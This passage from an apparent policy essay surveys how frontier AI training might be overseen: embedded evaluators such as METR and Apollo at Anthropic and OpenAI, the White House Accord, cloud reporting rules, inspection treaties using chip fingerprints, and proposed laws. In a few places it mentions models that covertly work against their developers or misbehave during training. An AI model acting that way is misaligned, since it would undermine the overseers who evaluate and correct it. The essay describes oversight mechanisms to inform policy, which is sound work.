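Trager and colleagues cite the success of existing regimes as a reason to think their proposed regime is feasible. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in traffic. But engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved over that period, so we can't tell how much of the drop ICAO caused. They also report that 76 percent of countries complied with the main international recommendations on money laundering in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. That measures whether countries adopted the rules, and they acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

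The shipping figures are also hard to interpret. The Paris MoU's detention rate rose from about 3 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025. Ships may have got worse, or inspectors may have got better at choosing which ones to board. The Paris MoU sees the increase as a possible sign of falling standards, but found no specific area of non-compliance that explained it.

These precedents show that countries can inspect foreign companies' property for decades without agreeing on who should own or register it, and that a small state with an open registry can be a competent regulator. They are much weaker evidence that rival powers would accept such oversight of a technology they are competing over. Governments also acted late in both industries. The Paris MoU followed a huge oil spill, and the Basel standards came a year after BCCI's collapse and about 15 years after Heimann recognized the problem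 in New York.

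## Oversight of frontier developers now in use or proposed

No government yet supervises frontier training the way examiners supervise a bank. The closest equivalent in late 2026 is a few small teams of private evaluators who work inside two American developers by invitation. Governments could do more through cloud companies and data centers, but most measures for doing so are still only proposed.

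### METR at Anthropic

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before anyone sells it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own controls, which testers working outside the company can't see. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in because it arose much earlier in development.

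In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that "each frontier AI company" give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive such access.

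Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

The evaluator METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but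 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can evidently disagree with Anthropic in public, but readers have little way to judge who is right.

A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". So a parliament in a country where Anthropic has staff and customers knows only what the public knows. A regulator with a legal right to the documents, such as the EU's AI Office, would be in a stronger position than a committee asking by letter.

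Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Someone overseeing the hypothetical Johor training run would need that information, including how many chips the developer booked and for how long. METR may well see it, but a government would learn it only if someone passed it on.

The comparison with bank examiners, which Anthropic itself makes, is imperfect because examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote before the November reports, which make METR look more independent than the essay suggests, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic set itself a December 15 target for proposing how governments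 could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations. Each organization has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
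| METR | Misbehavior in one very large training run | Checkpoints, the model's output during training, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

METR's assignment is the closest existing arrangement to an outside inspection of a training run. It covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it agreed with OpenAI beforehand on which run to cover.

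Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The evaluators can't publish what they learn in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may disclose the refusal.

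The Transluce agreement is the most restrictive of those with published terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but considers them a retreat from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer.

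These evaluators can follow a developer's work across borders. If METR had access to the San Francisco developer in the hypothetical run, it could read the records from Johor on the tenth day without going to Malaysia or asking its government. It would have no access to a Shanghai developer renting the building next door, because that company has not invited any evaluators. None of these evaluators can stop a run. They can warn the company, its board or the public, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that their work may achieve little if the findings do not influence the company's decisions.

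### The White House Accord

The US government has encouraged these arrangements without requiring them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

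On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company must hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also mentions a January date for board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

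The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first audits may have to start from each company's own rules. This matters less for a team like METR's, which brings its own methods, than for an ordinary auditor who checks conduct against a standard.

All six signatories have their headquarters in the United States, so the accord covers no foreign developers. Because the promises concern a company's models and management, they should apply to a signatory's training in Johor as much as in Texas. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, have not signed, which limits what the accord can achieve through data center operators.

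### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to give it information about their foreign customers. Under the first part of the proposal, a customer identification program, a cloud company would have to find out whether each customer was foreign and, if so, record details such as the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. It would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same.

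Under the second part, which covered training, a cloud company would have to tell Commerce, normally within 15 days, if it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Under the proposal, Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or countries.

The proposal would not have applied to the Johor run, because the customer is American. If the developer were in Shanghai, the result would depend on which company it had contracted with. The proposal covered "United States persons", which included the foreign branches of American companies but not their separately incorporated subsidiaries. A contract with the Texas company would therefore count, while one with its Malaysian subsidiary might count only if the subsidiary was reselling the parent's service.

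President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the basis for the training reports, set a provisional threshold of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center capable of 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000 H100s in Johor reach 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about 1 percent below the required speed, and nearly twice that speed on 8-bit numbers. A run split between Johor, Norway and Brazil would have fallen below the threshold at either precision. The order also told American developers to report their own frontier runs, and owners of very large clusters to report where those clusters were. For a time, the United States therefore had the beginnings of a system in which both the developer and the cluster owner would report on the same run.

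President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An order he signed in January 2021 still supports identifying customers, but the revoked order was the one that called for training reports. Commerce has never put the proposal into effect. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires licenses for chips but no reports on training.

The idea is better than its history suggests, because a cloud company usually knows about a large booking before the chips start running. Extending the duty to American customers would fix the most obvious gap. The cloud company would still be a poor judge of what a model could do, so a trigger based on chips and hours is more workable than one based on "potential capabilities".

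### Inspectors under an international agreement

Several researchers have proposed treaties under which inspectors could enter data centers. The host state would consent in advance, which would remove the legal barrier that keeps American officials out of data centers in Johor.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one way inspectors could verify what a developer says about a training run. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would record its training precisely enough for inspectors to repeat parts of it. Inspectors would then choose chips at random and check whether their fingerprints match the declared run. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, or a developer could train on hardware that inspectors didn't know about.

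Random choice makes this far cheaper than examining every chip. Suppose the developer in Johor secretly uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a second, undeclared model. If the inspectors pick 59 chips, the chance that they hit at least one of the 5,000 is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

Those 5,000 chips would need about six days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a visit every few days could catch a run of that size before it ended. The calculation assumes that nobody can tamper with the fingerprints and that the developer cannot influence the inspectors' choice.

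The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a much stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require countries to put any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and place those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. The Johor run is a hundred times larger than the threshold for the ban. The draft assigns responsibility by location, so each member would be responsible for the chips on its territory, regardless of the developer's nationality.

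Such an agreement could start with few members, because most AI computing power is in the United States and China. But these two governments also have the most to hide from each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely separate ways to check compliance, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers, and finds that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat. Whistleblowing could start sooner, but whistleblowers would mostly come from the developer's staff, so even a treaty that regulates data centers would depend partly on people at headquarters.

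### Amodei's plan and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Two proposals in the United States would turn voluntary oversight into law, but they differ in what they would regulate. Amodei's would regulate companies. The September essay addressed "each frontier AI company", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation for the same group. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. White's letter also mentions "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build its successors. The developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, two to three times as long as the whole Johor run, before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

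A law like this could apply to American developers training in Malaysia if Congress made that clear. To cover a developer in Shanghai, Congress would need another connection to the United States, such as American chips or sales to Americans. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". Amodei's company would probably find the rules easier to meet than a newcomer would, which is a reason to examine the details closely. However, a threshold high enough to cover only frontier developers would exempt most newcomers.

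Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the list would cover models already in use. Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

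A ban based on a model's traits creates a timing problem, because the developer in Johor may not know on the first day of training what the model will be able to do on the twentieth, and outsiders are unlikely to find out sooner. Any limit on recursive self-improvement has the same problem. A power meter on the supply cable may show that the chips are training a model, but not whether another AI designed the experiment.

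The table assumes that the authorities adopt each proposal in the form described.

| Arrangement | Works through | Learn of a run | Check it | Stop it | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (in use) | Developer's consent | Evaluators may, governments may not | Within the agreed access | No | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Developer's consent | Company's own auditor may | Auditor, against standards still to come | No | No |
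| 2024 cloud proposal (not in force) | American cloud company | Foreign customers only | Customer records | By restricting accounts | Cloud company |
| Inspection treaty (proposed) | Site | From declarations and chip tracking | Yes, on site | Through the host government | Through member governments |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Developer | From risk assessments | Resident evaluators | Government could block training | Depends on the statute |
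| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Type of system | Mostly from the developer | Mostly from the developer's tests | Ban and pause | Yes |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also mainly regulate the developer, while the EU AI Act mainly regulates the sale of the model. None of them clearly authorizes officials to halt a training run.

### Too much power for one home state

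Most frontier developers outside China are American, so a headquarters rule would give one government a say over nearly all of their training. Supporters of regulation may be among those most worried about this, because a government that can block a dangerous model can also block a useful one to punish its maker, or approve a dangerous one that its military wants.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a test of the worry. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense work.

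The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, so the two rulings can coexist. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

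The majority's reasoning is awkward for anyone who wants developers to supervise their models closely. It held Anthropic's ability to change a model's behavior after delivery against the company, but developers need that ability to correct a dangerous model. If the same government could also have vetoed Anthropic's next training run, the company would have had far more to lose by asking for limits.

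Still, the case is weaker evidence against headquarters rules than it first appears. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and a government can refuse to buy from foreign companies too, as the United States has done with Huawei. No official stopped or inspected any training. Having its headquarters in the United States made Anthropic more vulnerable, because so much of its business is there, but it also gave the company a constitutional right to free speech and a court willing to enforce it.

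The best reply to the objection is that the United States already has great power over these companies through purchasing, export licenses and informal pressure, and a statute could tie that power to stated grounds and quick review by a judge. Congress could also give decisions about training to an agency separate from the Pentagon. Baker and colleagues likewise want guardrails against abuse built into any verification system. The reply is less reassuring to people abroad, because American courts may protect Anthropic from the American government, but no court protects Malaysians if that government approves a training run that endangers them.

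### Host governments that need the investment

A location rule would spread authority among more governments, but many of them are in a poor position to use it. Malaysia depends heavily on data center investment, and lenders pulled back at the mere prospect of new American rules. A minister who ordered the power cut in Johor on the tenth day would show every other tenant that their power could be cut too. The developer could move its checkpoint to Norway, leaving Malaysia with an empty data center.

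Expertise is also scarce. Even the European Union began enforcement with a very small evaluation unit, and a smaller jurisdiction that hosts data centers would compete for the same specialists against developers that pay far more.

Home states also have a conflict of interest. The US government wants its developers to stay ahead of China, which may be one reason the accord has no penalties. But a developer's threat to leave is more believable when it only has to change data centers than when it has to move its staff.

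However, some of a host country's work takes little expertise. Malaysian officials could read a power meter, count racks and admit outside inspectors without being able to judge whether a model is safe. The international organization that Trager, Harack and colleagues propose could supply the specialists. Even with this help, Malaysia would still have to decide whether to cut the power and bear the resulting losses, unless Norway and the other likely hosts had agreed to refuse the same training run.
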